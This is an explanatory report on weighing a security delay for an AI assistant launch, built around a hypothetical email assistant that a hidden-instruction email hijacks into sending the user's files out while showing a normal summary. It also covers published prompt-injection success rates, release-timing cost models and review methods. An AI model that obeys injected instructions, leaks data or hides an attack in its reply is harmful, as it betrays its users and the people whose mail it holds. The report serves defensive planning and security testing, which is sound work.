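# Delaying an AI Product Launch for Security: Tradeoffs, Timelines and the Record of Incidents

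## The launch decision and the terms it uses

A security delay is a decision to hold back a product that is ready, or nearly ready, because someone has found a way to abuse it or because nobody has looked hard enough to rule one out. Software companies have faced this choice for decades, but it is harder with AI products, meaning AI models and the assistants, browsers and coding agents built on them. These products act on text from strangers, their behaviour varies from one run to the next, and engineers often cannot remove a flaw by correcting a line of code. Each week of waiting also means lost revenue, lost users or ground lost to competitors.

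In a hypothetical case, a company has built an assistant that can read its users' email, browse the web, open stored files and send messages. The assistant runs on the company's own servers and uses a language model rented from another developer. Launch is two weeks away. This week the company's testers sent a test account an ordinary-looking email with instructions hidden in it, then asked the assistant to summarise the inbox. On some tries, but not all, the assistant sent the user's files to an outside address and then displayed a normal summary.

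Anthropic explains the problem with much the same example in the July 2026 system card, or safety report, for its Claude Opus 5 model. An agent is asked to summarise an email, and hidden text instructs it to send out all recent internal communications. Anthropic considers such attacks especially dangerous when a model can both see private data and act for the user, and an email assistant would be of little use without both abilities.

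### Five options and what each leaves open

The company can ship on schedule with the flaw in the product, but an attacker may then find the flaw before the company fixes it. If the company knowingly takes that risk, a named person should sign a record of the decision, called a risk acceptance.

It can also ship on schedule with a mitigation, such as a filter that inspects each email before the assistant acts on it, or a rule that the user must approve every outgoing file. Mitigations vary widely in how much risk they remove. Anthropic tested browser use against an automated attacker that had 100 tries in each test environment. With Claude Opus 4.5, 8.0% of the attacks succeeded with no added safeguards, 7.6% with an older set of safeguards and 1.4% with an improved set. A team that shipped with the older set would have left its product almost as vulnerable as it was without safeguards.

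A partial launch can limit who gets the product or what it can do. An invitation-only launch to a thousand people with every feature switched on caps the total damage but leaves each of them fully exposed. Removing capabilities addresses the leak itself. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 essay by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, recommends a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. Under this rule, an assistant that had opened a stranger's email could access only what the company would let the stranger access. This would close the leak but also remove much of what users wanted the product for.

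If the company delays, no user is exposed before the launch. But a new date does not guarantee that the product will be secure by then. The repair may not work, and testers with more time may find more flaws, so the company may have to decide again whether to delay.

The last option is to cancel the product, or only the feature that causes the problem. David C thinks this is sometimes right, because a system that cannot tolerate the risk that remains after mitigation "may not be a good use case for LLMs" (large language models). Cancellation ends the company's own exposure, but people who want an email assistant may get one elsewhere, perhaps with the same weakness.

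### Naming what the testers found

The hostile email is an adversarial finding, which means that someone acting as an attacker discovered a way to make the product do harm or break its own rules. The testers found it by red teaming, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission.

The email is a prompt injection: instructions hidden in content that an AI system reads, which the system then follows against its user's interest. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on AI (NIST, 2025) calls this indirect prompt injection, and uses "direct prompt injection" when the person typing is the attacker. US government evaluators also use the term "agent hijacking". A jailbreak is an input that gets a model past its safeguards, as when a user coaxes out instructions that the developer trained the model to refuse. A universal jailbreak works across a wide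 range of forbidden requests. A jailbreaker is usually a user working against the developer's rules, but NIST points out that the user is often the victim of a hidden instruction, so the invented assistant's customers cannot protect themselves by following the rules.

Severity is the harm a flaw does when someone exploits it. On Microsoft's published scale for AI systems, a prompt injection is Critical if it lets an attacker take another user's data with no action by that user, and Important if the user must do something, such as click. The invented flaw could fit either rating, because the user clicked nothing but did ask for a summary, which is a normal use of the assistant. If the assistant also reads new mail unprompted, the flaw is clearly Critical.

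An attack that rarely succeeds can still be severe. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first released in January 2025, staff of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tried to hijack an agent into performing five tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57%, with large differences between tasks. File theft seldom succeeded, but CAISI warned against dismissing it because one success does far more damage than any number of harmless emails.

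Two weeks leave room for a compressed review, meaning a security review that the launch date limits to a few days or weeks, regardless of what remains untested. A full audit takes as long as its scope requires, and it covers design, code, model behaviour, connected tools and a retest of the fixes. Neither can prove that no flaws remain. NIST cautions that evaluations may underestimate what attackers with more time, resources or luck can find. Goldman (2025), in *AI security risks are in the spotlight*, reports that Sven Cattell, who founded the AI Village at the Def Con hacker conference, called red teaming "B.S." because a small team will always fail to think of some use or edge case. That is a good argument against treating a clean result as proof, but a weaker one against testing. Cattell's own remedy, a shared system for disclosing and fixing AI flaws, needs people who look for them.

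The window of exposure is the time between a flaw becoming reachable by attackers and its fix taking effect. For the hypothetical assistant, this window opens on launch day, regardless of when testers reported the flaw, so delaying the launch keeps the flaw out of attackers' reach. Residual risk is the expected harm from flaws that remain at launch, known or unknown. David C calls prompt injection as a whole a residual risk, arguing that no product or appliance removes it, so the risk's owner has to manage it through how the system is designed, built and operated.

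### How AI flaws differ from ordinary bugs

An exploit for a typical software bug works nearly every time, but an attack on a language model succeeds only with some probability, because the same request can produce different output on each run. Tests therefore measure the attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed. When CAISI repeated its five hijacking attacks 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. That experiment used a 2024 model. Newer models do much better, but repeated attempts still raise the chance of success. On a benchmark of 1,130 hidden-instruction attacks, Anthropic puts the chance of a successful attack on Claude Opus 5 at 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within fifteen. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it reports 3.1% and 20.0%. Anthropic ran the comparison itself, so the gap between companies deserves more caution than the rise with repeated attempts.

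If those attempts were independent, a 3.1% success rate per attempt would compound to about 38% over fifteen attempts. The measured rate was 20%, so they are not independent, which suggests that some targets are easy to compromise while others resist no matter how often the attacker tries. For a launch team, the number of targets matters at least as much as the number of attempts on each. At the benchmark rate of 0.2% per attempt, an attacker who emails 10,000 users of the assistant would cause about twenty leaks, though nobody has shown that this rate applies to real inboxes.

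An attack's success rate also depends on the attacker and the setting. CAISI found that the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time against its 2024 model, while one that red teamers developed for that model succeeded 81% of the time. VentureBeat reports that results for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, varied similarly across settings. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. With a graphical interface and extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the rate reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. By July, Anthropic reported that attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in only one of 14 computer-use scenarios, with 200 attempts per scenario. A team told that a model resists prompt injection therefore needs to know which attackers and settings that claim covers.

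The broadest public evidence comes from a competition in which 464 people attacked 13 leading models, mostly from 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 8,648 successes in about 272,000 attempts. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes accumulated at a roughly constant pace throughout, with no sign that the attackers were running out of ideas. In one scenario, a spoofed marketing email made an assistant mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The attackers had advantages that real ones usually lack, including a view of the agent's earlier conversation, and Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to a single-turn attack. The rates do not measure how often attacks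 occur in the world.

They also found attack strategies that worked across model families and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, attacks that beat the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but the reverse did not hold. So a hostile message written for another company's product may work on the invented assistant on its first day.

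Many of these flaws cannot be traced to a line of code. The closest equivalent in conventional software is SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form, for example, and the database runs them. NIST notes that in both cases data and instructions travel in the same channel. David C agrees about the cause but thinks the comparison is dangerous, because the fix for SQL injection does not work for language models. Programmers can use parameterised queries, which guarantee that a database never treats user input as a command. A language model has no such division to enforce. It predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from all the text so far, and training it to prefer some passages over others only changes the odds that an attack succeeds. Engineers can still fix flaws in the code around the model, such as a badly set file permission, in the ordinary way. David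 C would put most of the effort there, into fixed limits on what the system can do after the model has gone wrong.

People disagree about whether prompt injection will remain unfixable. The security specialist Bruce Schneier writes in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that prevention is impossible in the general case, though defenders are getting much better at blocking specific cases. A commenter objected that the supporting paper concerns jailbreaks, and that other model architectures might keep trusted and untrusted text apart. The objection is fair, but it does not help a team two weeks from launch.

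The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Anthropic ran 129 browser scenarios with ten attempts in each, and no attack succeeded with its strongest safeguards on. Without them, attacks succeeded in 11 of the 129 scenarios with extended thinking on, so much of the protection came from the layers around the model. Zero in 129 is also compatible with a small failure rate. By a common rule of thumb, the upper limit at 95% confidence is 3 divided by the number of trials, or about 2.3% of comparable scenarios. The result is a large advance on the previous year but not a solution, particularly for a company whose product has different tools and no such safeguards.

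AI products are in one respect easier to repair than many older software products. The company hosts the assistant, so it can switch off a tool, tighten a filter or rewrite the model's standing instructions within hours, and customers don't have to install anything. Changing the model itself takes longer, and in this case the company cannot do it because the model belongs to someone else.

A developer cannot reverse the release of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who has downloaded them can run the model without asking the developer and, as NIST describes, retrain it to strip out its refusals. The developer can issue a corrected version but cannot recall the copies, so their window of exposure never closes. A mistaken launch of a hosted assistant, by contrast, is partly reversible, although any files it leaked stay leaked.

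### Demonstrations, exploitation and test accidents

People use "AI security incident" for three kinds of event that affect a launch decision differently. In a demonstration, researchers show that an attack works, usually on accounts they control, without causing any loss. In exploitation, an attacker uses the flaw against real users. In a test accident, a model causes harm while its developer is testing it, for instance by getting into an outsider's computer system during a cybersecurity exercise. Only demonstrations and exploitation count as post-launch incidents, and only if users already had the product. The invented email uses the method of a demonstration, but it remains a finding because the assistant has not launched.

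Official definitions differ. OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) calls actual harms "AI incidents" and potential dangers "AI hazards". A harmless demonstration of a flaw therefore counts as a hazard. An accident during testing can count as an incident, however, because the full definition, which beSpacific reproduces, covers harm from the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system. A count of incidents under the OECD's definition may include events that no launch date could have affected and omit flaws that researchers proved in products on sale.

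A demonstration shows that an attack is possible but gives little evidence of how often anyone will try it. Known cases of exploitation are better evidence of frequency, but they probably undercount it because victims may not notice an attack. In most of the competition scenarios, an attack scored only if the agent's final answer concealed it, and thousands of attacks met that standard. A victim of the invented email would also see an ordinary summary and have no reason to report an attack.

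Test accidents are evidence about how well a developer contains its experiments. They can matter a good deal. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic cites recent disclosures about model behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations as a reason for greater uncertainty. But test accidents are not harms from launching too early. A delay adds weeks of testing and, without good containment, more chances for such an accident.

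## Weighing a week of delay against the expected loss

The company with the email assistant loses money for each week it delays, and it can expect to lose money for each week attackers can reach the flaw. Simple arithmetic is enough to compare the two when the company knows of a single flaw, but not when testers are still looking for more.

### One known flaw

Suppose the repair takes W weeks, whether the company launches first or waits. If it launches first, attackers can reach the flaw for those W weeks. The hazard rate, h, is the chance per week that someone exploits the flaw, and L is the loss if that happens. The expected loss from launching first is about h × W × L.

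Waiting W weeks costs the company D × W, where D is the permanent loss from each week of delay, such as the business of a customer who signs with a rival. D excludes revenue that arrives later.

W appears in both amounts, so it cancels. Delay is cheaper when the hazard rate h is greater than D / L. A longer repair increases both amounts but does not change which choice is cheaper.

In a hypothetical case, an exploit would cost the company $30m and each week of delay would cost $0.5m. The break-even hazard is 0.5 / 30, or about 1.7% a week, which amounts to an even chance that someone exploits the flaw within about 41 weeks. If the repair takes four weeks and the hazard is 3% a week, launching now has an expected cost of $3.6m and waiting costs $2m. At a hazard of 1% a week, the expected cost of launching falls to $1.2m, so the company should ship.

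The same comparison applies to launching with a mitigation. If the hazard fell in proportion to the success rate of attacks, a filter as good as Anthropic's improved browser safeguards would cut it from 3% to about 0.5%, and the company could launch with the filter and finish the repair afterwards. A filter no better than the older safeguards would leave the hazard at about 2.9%, well above break-even. Real attackers can try again after a failure, so the hazard would probably fall by less than the success rate.

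### Where the simple rule fails

Repairs may take longer after launch, because engineers have to avoid breaking a product in use. If the work takes four weeks before launch and eight weeks after, the break-even hazard halves to about 0.8%. The difference is largest for software that customers must update themselves. August, Dao and Kim give the example of WannaCry, a ransomware attack that struck more than 200,000 computers in over 150 countries. Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier, but the owners of those computers had not installed it. A hosted assistant avoids that problem. If its engineers can switch off the dangerous tool within a day, the repair may even be faster after launch, which would raise the break-even hazard.

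The hazard may also change from week to week, because launch publicity attracts attackers. Suppose the hazard is normally 1% but triples during the first four weeks. If the repair takes four weeks, the company faces a 3% hazard the whole time the flaw is open. If it used the long-run figure of 1% instead, it would wrongly decide to ship.

The rule also fails for very long repairs, because h × W × L assumes that the company can suffer the loss repeatedly. If the loss can happen only once, the expected loss can never exceed $30m, while the cost of delay keeps growing. At a 3% hazard, waiting is cheaper for repairs of up to about 44 weeks, and launching is cheaper for longer ones.

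The company can estimate the harm from leaked files and include it in L, but the rule still omits the value of being able to decide later. If the company waits, it can still launch next week, but it cannot undo a leak that happens after launching today. Being able to decide later is valuable when the company is about to learn more.

Suppose the company thinks there is an 80% chance that the hazard is 0.5% a week and a 20% chance that it is 5%. The average is 1.4%, just below break-even. With a four-week repair, launching now has an expected cost of $1.68m and waiting all four weeks costs $2m, so under the rule the company should launch. Now suppose one week of testing would reveal the true hazard. The company could wait that week, at a cost of $0.5m, and then decide. If the hazard was low, it would launch, at a further expected cost of $0.45m. If the hazard was high, it would wait three more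 weeks, at a further cost of $1.5m. This plan would cost an expected $1.16m, less than either launching now or waiting all four weeks.

The plan's advantage depends on how much it costs to undo a launch. If testers could learn just as much with the product on sale, and the company could withdraw it at no cost, launching first would cost slightly less, at $1.08m. If a withdrawal costs more than $0.4m, for example because of broken contracts, waiting a week is cheaper. A real test would be less conclusive than the one in this example. If no possible result would change the company's decision, the week of testing has no value.

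### Flaws that nobody has found yet

The hidden email was one finding from one round of tests, and more testing would probably reveal more flaws. In the *Journal of Systems and Software* in 1980, K. Okumoto and A. Goel published the standard model for deciding when to stop testing. It is based on the idea that flaws become harder to find as fewer remain.

Let a be the number of flaws in the product at the start and m(T) the number that testers have found after T weeks. Each week they find a fixed fraction, b, of the flaws that remain. Kumar, Anand and colleagues (2015), in *Optimal Release Time Decision from Fuzzy Mathematical Programming Perspective*, write this as dm/dt = b(a − m). With no flaws found at the start, the solution is:

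m(T) = a(1 − e^(−bT))

The curve rises quickly at first and then flattens as it approaches a.

The model has three costs. Dealing with a flaw during testing costs c1. Dealing with it after launch costs c2, which is larger and can include the damage that attackers do. Each week of testing costs c3, which here means the testers' pay plus the cost of delay. The total cost of launching after T weeks is:

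C(T) = c1 × m(T) + c2 × (a − m(T)) + c3 × T

Another week of testing adds c3 to the bill. It also moves some flaws from the expensive group to the cheap one, saving c2 − c1 on each. Testers find flaws at the rate a × b × e^(−bT), so the total cost is lowest when the saving from one more week just equals its price:

(c2 − c1) × a × b × e^(−bT) = c3

Solving for T gives the best time to stop:

T* = (1/b) × ln(ab(c2 − c1) / c3)

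A further week of testing saves more than it costs only before this point. If ab(c2 − c1) is no larger than c3, even the first week is not worth the cost.

As an invented example, suppose the assistant has 20 unknown flaws, testers find a quarter of the remainder each week, every flaw that reaches users costs an extra $0.4m, and each week of delay costs $0.5m. The expression inside the logarithm is 20 × 0.25 × 0.4 / 0.5 = 4, so testing should stop after about 5.5 weeks, with 15 flaws found and 5 left. At that point testers are finding 1.25 flaws a week, which saves $0.5m, the same as the weekly cost of delay.

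The company plans to launch in two weeks. About 12 of the 20 flaws would remain by then, and the total extra cost would be about $5.9m, compared with $4.8m at the best date. In this example, the planned launch is three and a half weeks too early, and keeping that date would add about $1.1m to the cost.

Changing the inputs one at a time has some surprising effects:

| Change to the invented example | Weeks of testing | Flaws left at launch |
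|---|---|---|
| No change | 5.5 | 5 |
| Damage per flaw doubles to $0.8m | 8.3 | 2.5 |
| Twice as many flaws at the start | 8.3 | 5 |
| Testers work twice as fast (b = 0.5) | 4.2 | 2.5 |
| Testers work at a fifth of the speed (b = 0.05) | 0 | 20 |

Each doubling of the damage adds only about 2.8 weeks to the best delay. This is ln(2) / b, the time testers need to find half of the remaining flaws. Expensive breaches therefore justify a six-month delay only if the damages are enormous or the testers are very slow. But when testers are slow enough, the best delay drops to zero. The company then ships at once with all 20 flaws because testing would cost more than it saved, which is not evidence that the product is safe.

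The number of flaws left at the best launch date is c3 / (b(c2 − c1)), which does not depend on how many there were at the start. A carelessly built product needs more weeks of testing than a carefully built one, but both have five flaws left at their best launch dates.

The $0.4m is an average over flaws attackers exploit and flaws they never notice. It could represent, for example, a 1.3% chance of a $30m loss. *Optimal Release Time for Software Systems Considering Cost, Testing-Effort, and Test Efficiency* (Huang and Lyu, 2005) cites work by Barry Boehm for an older rule that correcting an error in operation usually costs about ten times as much as correcting it in testing. That ratio covers only repairs, and the damage from a breach can be far larger than the repair bill.

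### How the formula performs on real data

In practice, a team has to estimate a and b from the flaws it has found so far, and early estimates can be badly wrong. In *Online Optimal Release Time for Non-homogeneous Poisson Process Software Reliability Growth Model*, Nagaraju and Fiondella tested what happens when a team follows the formula as the data come in. Using a published record of 397 software faults, they re-estimated the model at regular intervals and noted when the best release date appeared to have passed.

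Releasing at the first such signal cost about 21% more than releasing at the optimal time, which could be calculated only from the complete record. Waiting for another 20 updates cut the excess to about 5%, and by the 42nd it was 0.3%. The first signal came too soon, probably because an early lull in discoveries can make it seem that no flaws remain.

Nagaraju and Fiondella used one data set and illustrative prices, and they found the best amount of extra waiting with hindsight. They also assumed the 397 recorded faults were all that existed, which they concede is unlikely. Still, the cost curve gives a reason for some caution. In the invented example, stopping 2.8 weeks too early costs about $0.6m, compared with about $0.4m for stopping too late by the same amount.

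The model fits AI products even less well. Huang and Lyu list its usual assumptions: engineers fix each fault immediately and correctly, no fix introduces a new fault, and the detection rate stays constant. Prompt injection does not meet these assumptions, because a repair that only lowers its success rate leaves the flaw partly in place.

The assumption that the curve flattens is also in doubt. In the large prompt-injection competition described by Dziemian and colleagues, successful attacks accumulated at a roughly constant pace. If testers kept finding flaws at a constant rate, the formula would not give a best launch date, because either every extra week of delay would be worthwhile or none would. The competition counted successful attacks, many of which may have used the same weakness, so it does not prove that the supply of flaws is endless. But a team should look for signs that its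 own discoveries are slowing before it relies on the curve. Measured discovery rates are a better guide than the 25% in the example.

### Testing that continues after launch

Okumoto and Goel's formula also assumes that testing ends on launch day, but a company with a hosted product can keep testing and fixing flaws after that. *The Development, Testing, and Release of Software Systems in the Internet Age* (Roy and Bagchi, 2004) models testers and users as racing to find flaws after launch. Each group finds a share of the flaws proportional to its speed, and the company pays the higher price only for those that users find.

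With security flaws, testers are racing attackers rather than users, because victims can't report a leak that is hidden from them. Suppose the company launches after 5.5 weeks with five flaws left and keeps testing, and attackers find flaws as fast as its testers do. The testers would find about half of the five first and prevent about $1m of damage. Testing after launch costs less than testing before it, because the company still pays the testers but no longer loses business by waiting. Since testers will catch some of the flaws after launch, the last weeks of testing before launch are worth less, and the best launch date is earlier.

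Jiang, Sarkar and Jacob (2012), in *Postrelease Testing and Software Release Policy for Enterprise-Level Systems*, reach the same conclusion for software built for a particular organisation. With testing after release, the best policy is to ship earlier and with more undetected bugs, yet the total expected cost and the expected number of failures in use are both lower. The results hold when the company is uncertain how much delay will cost. They depend on the company continuing to test, and a company that promises this before a launch can easily abandon it when the next product needs the same people.

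Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2006) argue in *Sell First, Fix Later* that having more customers makes it more attractive for a software company to release a buggier product early and repair it later. The company pays once to develop a patch and can then distribute it to any number of customers for almost nothing, so the cost per customer falls as the number of customers grows. Makers of physical goods lack this option, since a recall costs more with every unit sold.

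*Patching the Cloud* compares vendors that run their software for customers with vendors whose customers install it themselves. In the model, the hosting vendor maximises its profit by releasing earlier, with more defects, and patching a smaller proportion of them, even though it bears more of the cost of defects.

### Bug bounties and earlier release

A company can also pay outsiders to look for flaws. A bug bounty rewards the first person to report a valid flaw, usually on condition that they keep it secret until it is fixed. In *Merchants of vulnerabilities*, Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang (2026) model a company that chooses its release date and the size of its bounties together. In their model, delay reduces the value of the launch at an accelerating rate and makes a severe flaw less likely to remain, with diminishing returns. After release, ethical hackers and criminals compete to find any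 remaining flaw, and only the first to find it gains anything.

A larger bounty draws more effort from ethical hackers, so they more often find flaws before malicious hackers do. The company then pays for a report instead of possibly suffering a breach. Because flaws that remain at launch do less damage on average, another week of pre-launch testing prevents less loss, and the company releases earlier than it would without a bounty.

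Gal-Or and colleagues call this a conditional result of their basic model. If repairs are slow, a reported flaw stays open and the case for releasing earlier can disappear. Poor or duplicate reports, including those mass-produced with AI tools, can take up staff time needed to check the good ones. The effect on timing also weakens if delay costs the company little. The bounty must also compete with what criminals can earn, which for some flaws is more than the company would find worthwhile to pay.

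These conditions are hard to meet with prompt injection. An ethical hacker can report a new attack in an afternoon, but a company without a reliable fix learns only that it is exposed. That knowledge can still be worth the bounty if the company is prepared to switch off the affected tool. Gal-Or and colleagues regard bounties as a complement to thorough testing, so a company that plans a bounty still needs to do its own review.

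### Losses that fall on other people

So far L has covered only the company's losses. Suppose a leak would also cost its users $90m. The total loss is then $120m, and the break-even hazard falls from 1.7% to 0.4% a week. But delay also costs users if the assistant is useful to them. If that cost is $1m a week, the combined cost of delay is $1.5m a week and the break-even hazard rises to 1.25%.

Counting other people's losses can therefore favour a longer or shorter delay. It favours a longer one when the ratio of losses from a breach to losses from a late launch is higher for users than for the company.

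Arora, Caulkins and Telang find that a monopolist releases its product later and with fewer bugs than would be best for society. Its high price keeps some customers away, and with fewer customers it has less reason to release early and pay for patches. In a 2003 working paper, they find that under competition, the firm that offers customers more value enters earlier than a monopolist would, with more bugs at first and more investment in fixing them. Since several companies are competing to sell AI assistants, the monopoly result is weak support for telling any of them to hurry.

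An email assistant holds messages from people other than the customers who chose to buy it. These people would suffer from a leak but gain little or nothing from an early launch, so counting them can only strengthen the case for delay.

If the company were liable for other people's losses, it would have to count them in its own decision. Kim, Chen and Mukhopadhyay (2011), in *The Effect of Liability and Patch Release on Software Security*, find that how well liability works depends heavily on how losses differ between customers. Patching can help however losses are distributed, as long as patches are cheap to develop or install. Neither remedy helps much with stolen files, because a patch cannot recover them and a victim may be unable to show which product leaked them. Gal-Or and colleagues leave users' losses out of their model. They point out that when a company keeps a flaw secret during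 repairs, users do not know to take precautions.

### Rare disasters and attackers who adapt

A rare outcome can account for most of the average loss. Suppose 99 exploitations in 100 would cost $5m and the other would cost $2.5 billion. The average loss is about $30m, the same as in the first example. But a team that looked at 20 past incidents would have about an 82% chance of seeing only $5m losses. If it did, it would put the break-even hazard at 10% a week, six times too high.

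Even with the right average loss, the rule treats a likely small loss and an unlikely ruinous one as equal whenever h × L is the same, though few owners would. A company worth $200m cannot pay a $2.5 billion loss, so most of it would fall on users, lenders or the public. If the company counts only what it can lose itself, the worst case shrinks from $2.5 billion to $200m and the average loss from $30m to about $7m. Its break-even hazard then rises to about 7%, so the limit on its own losses makes it more willing to launch. The release models described here don't prevent this mistake, because they minimise expected cost or maximise expected profit. To address it, a company can set a maximum tolerable loss outside the formula and remove any capability that could cause a larger one, whatever the averages are.

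The hazard rate also depends on the product's success. Choi, Fershtman and Gandal (2005) argue that large networks are more vulnerable because they give hackers a greater incentive to look for flaws. In Gal-Or and colleagues' model, each criminal's effort rises in proportion to the expected payoff and to the chance that a severe flaw remains. An unpublicized trial with a thousand users may therefore be a poor guide to the hazard after a public launch. If the hazard and the loss both grow in proportion to the number of users, doubling the users quadruples the expected loss per week. The cost of delay may grow too, but it would have to quadruple to keep the balance the same.

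### Inputs that nobody has measured

A team two weeks from launch has no measured value for h, L or D. Evidence from other products on how quickly attackers exploit flaws and on the cost of delay can narrow the guesses, but it involves different tools, users and attackers. Kumar and colleagues note that managers can often make only ambiguous statements about their goals and resources. They therefore let managers state a target with some tolerance, for instance a reliability of 95% with anything down to 80% partly acceptable. This method accommodates vague goals, but managers still need a separate estimate of how likely an attack is.

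Ranges show the team's uncertainty better than single figures. If the team estimates L at $10m to $100m and D at $0.25m to $1m a week, the break-even hazard could be anywhere from 0.25% to 10%. A flaw that attackers are already exploiting in similar products may have a hazard above that range, in which case the company should wait. An obscure flaw that requires physical access to the company's servers may fall below it. If the hazard falls within the range, the team can't decide from the calculation alone. It should find out which input would change the answer and spend its remaining days refining that estimate. The team should also write down its estimates before calculating the result, because otherwise someone determined to launch can choose a hazard rate low enough to justify it.

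## What a short security review finds and what a full one adds

The company with the email assistant can still learn a good deal about its product in the two weeks left before launch. How much it learns depends on the reviewers' time, access and methods. An automated tool can check every source file overnight, but it would not have flagged the hidden email, because no single line of code was wrong. A person might think of that attack in an afternoon.

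### Five forms of review

Companies often combine several forms of review. The lengths below are typical, and contracts vary.

| Form of review | Usual length | Access | Method | Likely blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated scan | Hours to days | Source code, the running product or both | Tools look for known patterns or send stock attacks | Design mistakes and new kinds of attack |
| Time-limited red team | Days to two weeks | Usually the running product | People attack it as outsiders would | Anything they have no time to try, and causes they cannot see |
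| External evaluation | Several weeks | The model or product, sometimes with safeguards off | Outside specialists run planned tests and their own attacks | Connected systems beyond the agreed scope, and later changes |
| Full audit | Often months | Design, code, model, connected tools and staff | Reviewers examine each part, attack the whole and retest the fixes | Attacks that nobody has invented yet, and later features |
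| Bug bounty | Continuing | Whatever participants can reach | Outsiders choose their own targets and earn a reward for each valid report | Parts of the product where the rewards don't justify the effort |

A scan of the email assistant could find a file permission that an engineer had set too loosely, but it could not identify the risk of letting one program both read strangers' mail and send files. An auditor with the design documents could raise that risk on the first day. A red team working from outside would see the leak without knowing whether the filter had missed the message or an engineer had forgotten to connect the filter.

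Testers' access matters most when several safeguards overlap. In Anthropic's browser tests of Claude Opus 5, attacks succeeded in 11 scenarios, but only with the safeguards off. Outside testers with access only to the protected product would have seen no successful attacks and missed those 11 weaknesses, which attackers could exploit once they found a way past the safeguards.

A bug bounty usually starts at launch or later. It can shorten the time that flaws remain open to attack, but it comes too late to inform the launch decision unless the company invites some researchers to a private trial before launch.

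### How many attempts are enough

If an attack succeeds with probability p on each try, it fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If an attack works 1% of the time, a tester who makes 100 independent tries has a 63% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. With 20 tries, the chance is only 18%.

The same formula shows how little a clean result proves. If the true success rate is p, all n of the testers' attempts will fail with probability (1 − p)^n. Statisticians commonly rule out any rate that would produce this result less than 5% of the time, so the highest rate not ruled out satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. The upper limit is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

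If 300 attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be about 1%, which would mean about 10,000 successes in a million hostile inputs. The rate may be much lower, or even zero, but testers cannot establish that from 300 attempts. They would need about 30,000 failed attempts to lower the upper limit to one in 10,000, and about three million to lower it to one in a million.

People can't make that many attempts by hand in two weeks. A tester who makes 50 a day would reach 500 in ten working days, for an upper limit of 0.6%. An automated system that makes 30,000 a day would reach 300,000 in the same time, for an upper limit of one in 100,000. If only the number of attempts mattered, the company could make up for a short schedule by renting more computers.

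But the formula assumes that the attempts are independent. Suppose 300 attempts consist of ten ideas, each reworded 30 times, and all versions of an idea succeed or fail together. The testers have then made only ten independent attempts, and the upper limit is about 26%, not 1%. Even an overnight run with thousands of near-copies can amount to only a few independent attempts. A longer review helps if the testers use the time to think of different attacks.

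### Repeated attempts in published tests

Developers now publish results for repeated attempts, so readers can check how far the attempts are independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, which used attacks the firm considered very strong. VentureBeat and Schneier on Security report Anthropic's figures for two later models. The last column below applies the formula to the first-attempt rate.

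| Model and test | First attempt | After repeated attempts | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, hidden-instruction benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7% |

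For the first ten or fifteen attempts, the formula is slightly too pessimistic. By 100 it is far off, which again suggests that some targets never break. In a simple model, each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success on 63% of the test cases and no chance on the rest. This model predicts success rates of 4.7% after one attempt, 34% after ten and 63% after 100, almost exactly what Gray Swan measured for Opus 4.5. Three data points cannot prove the model, and a better attack might break the other 37% of cases.

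If the model is roughly right, it can help a team divide a limited number of attempts. Testers with 1,000 attempts can expect to break about 34 scenarios if they make ten attempts in each of 100, but only about six if they make 100 attempts in each of ten. Spreading the attempts widely finds more flaws, so it suits a short review, but ten attempts per scenario would miss nearly half of the scenarios that attackers could eventually break. For the few actions that could do the most damage, such as sending files to an outside address, the company also needs many attempts per scenario.

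A good result for one model may not carry over to the next. According to figures on Schneier on Security, Opus 5's 15-attempt rate on the hidden-instruction benchmark was less than half its predecessor's, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol barely improved on GPT-5.5's 20.8%. The other GPT-5.6 variants were less robust than Sol. Meta's Muse Spark, the most robust model from any company other than Anthropic, had a rate of 16.5%. If the email company's supplier replaces the model in the final two weeks, the company should repeat its most important tests.

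### Attackers who adapt

Attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded on 0.5% of attempts in the benchmark. In a coding environment, an adaptive attacker built by Gray Swan succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts without safeguards and 2.09% with them, according to a later VentureBeat article on the model's system card. The two tests differed in several ways, so adaptation may not explain the whole fourteenfold gap. But a company that had seen only the benchmark result would have badly underestimated its risk in the coding environment.

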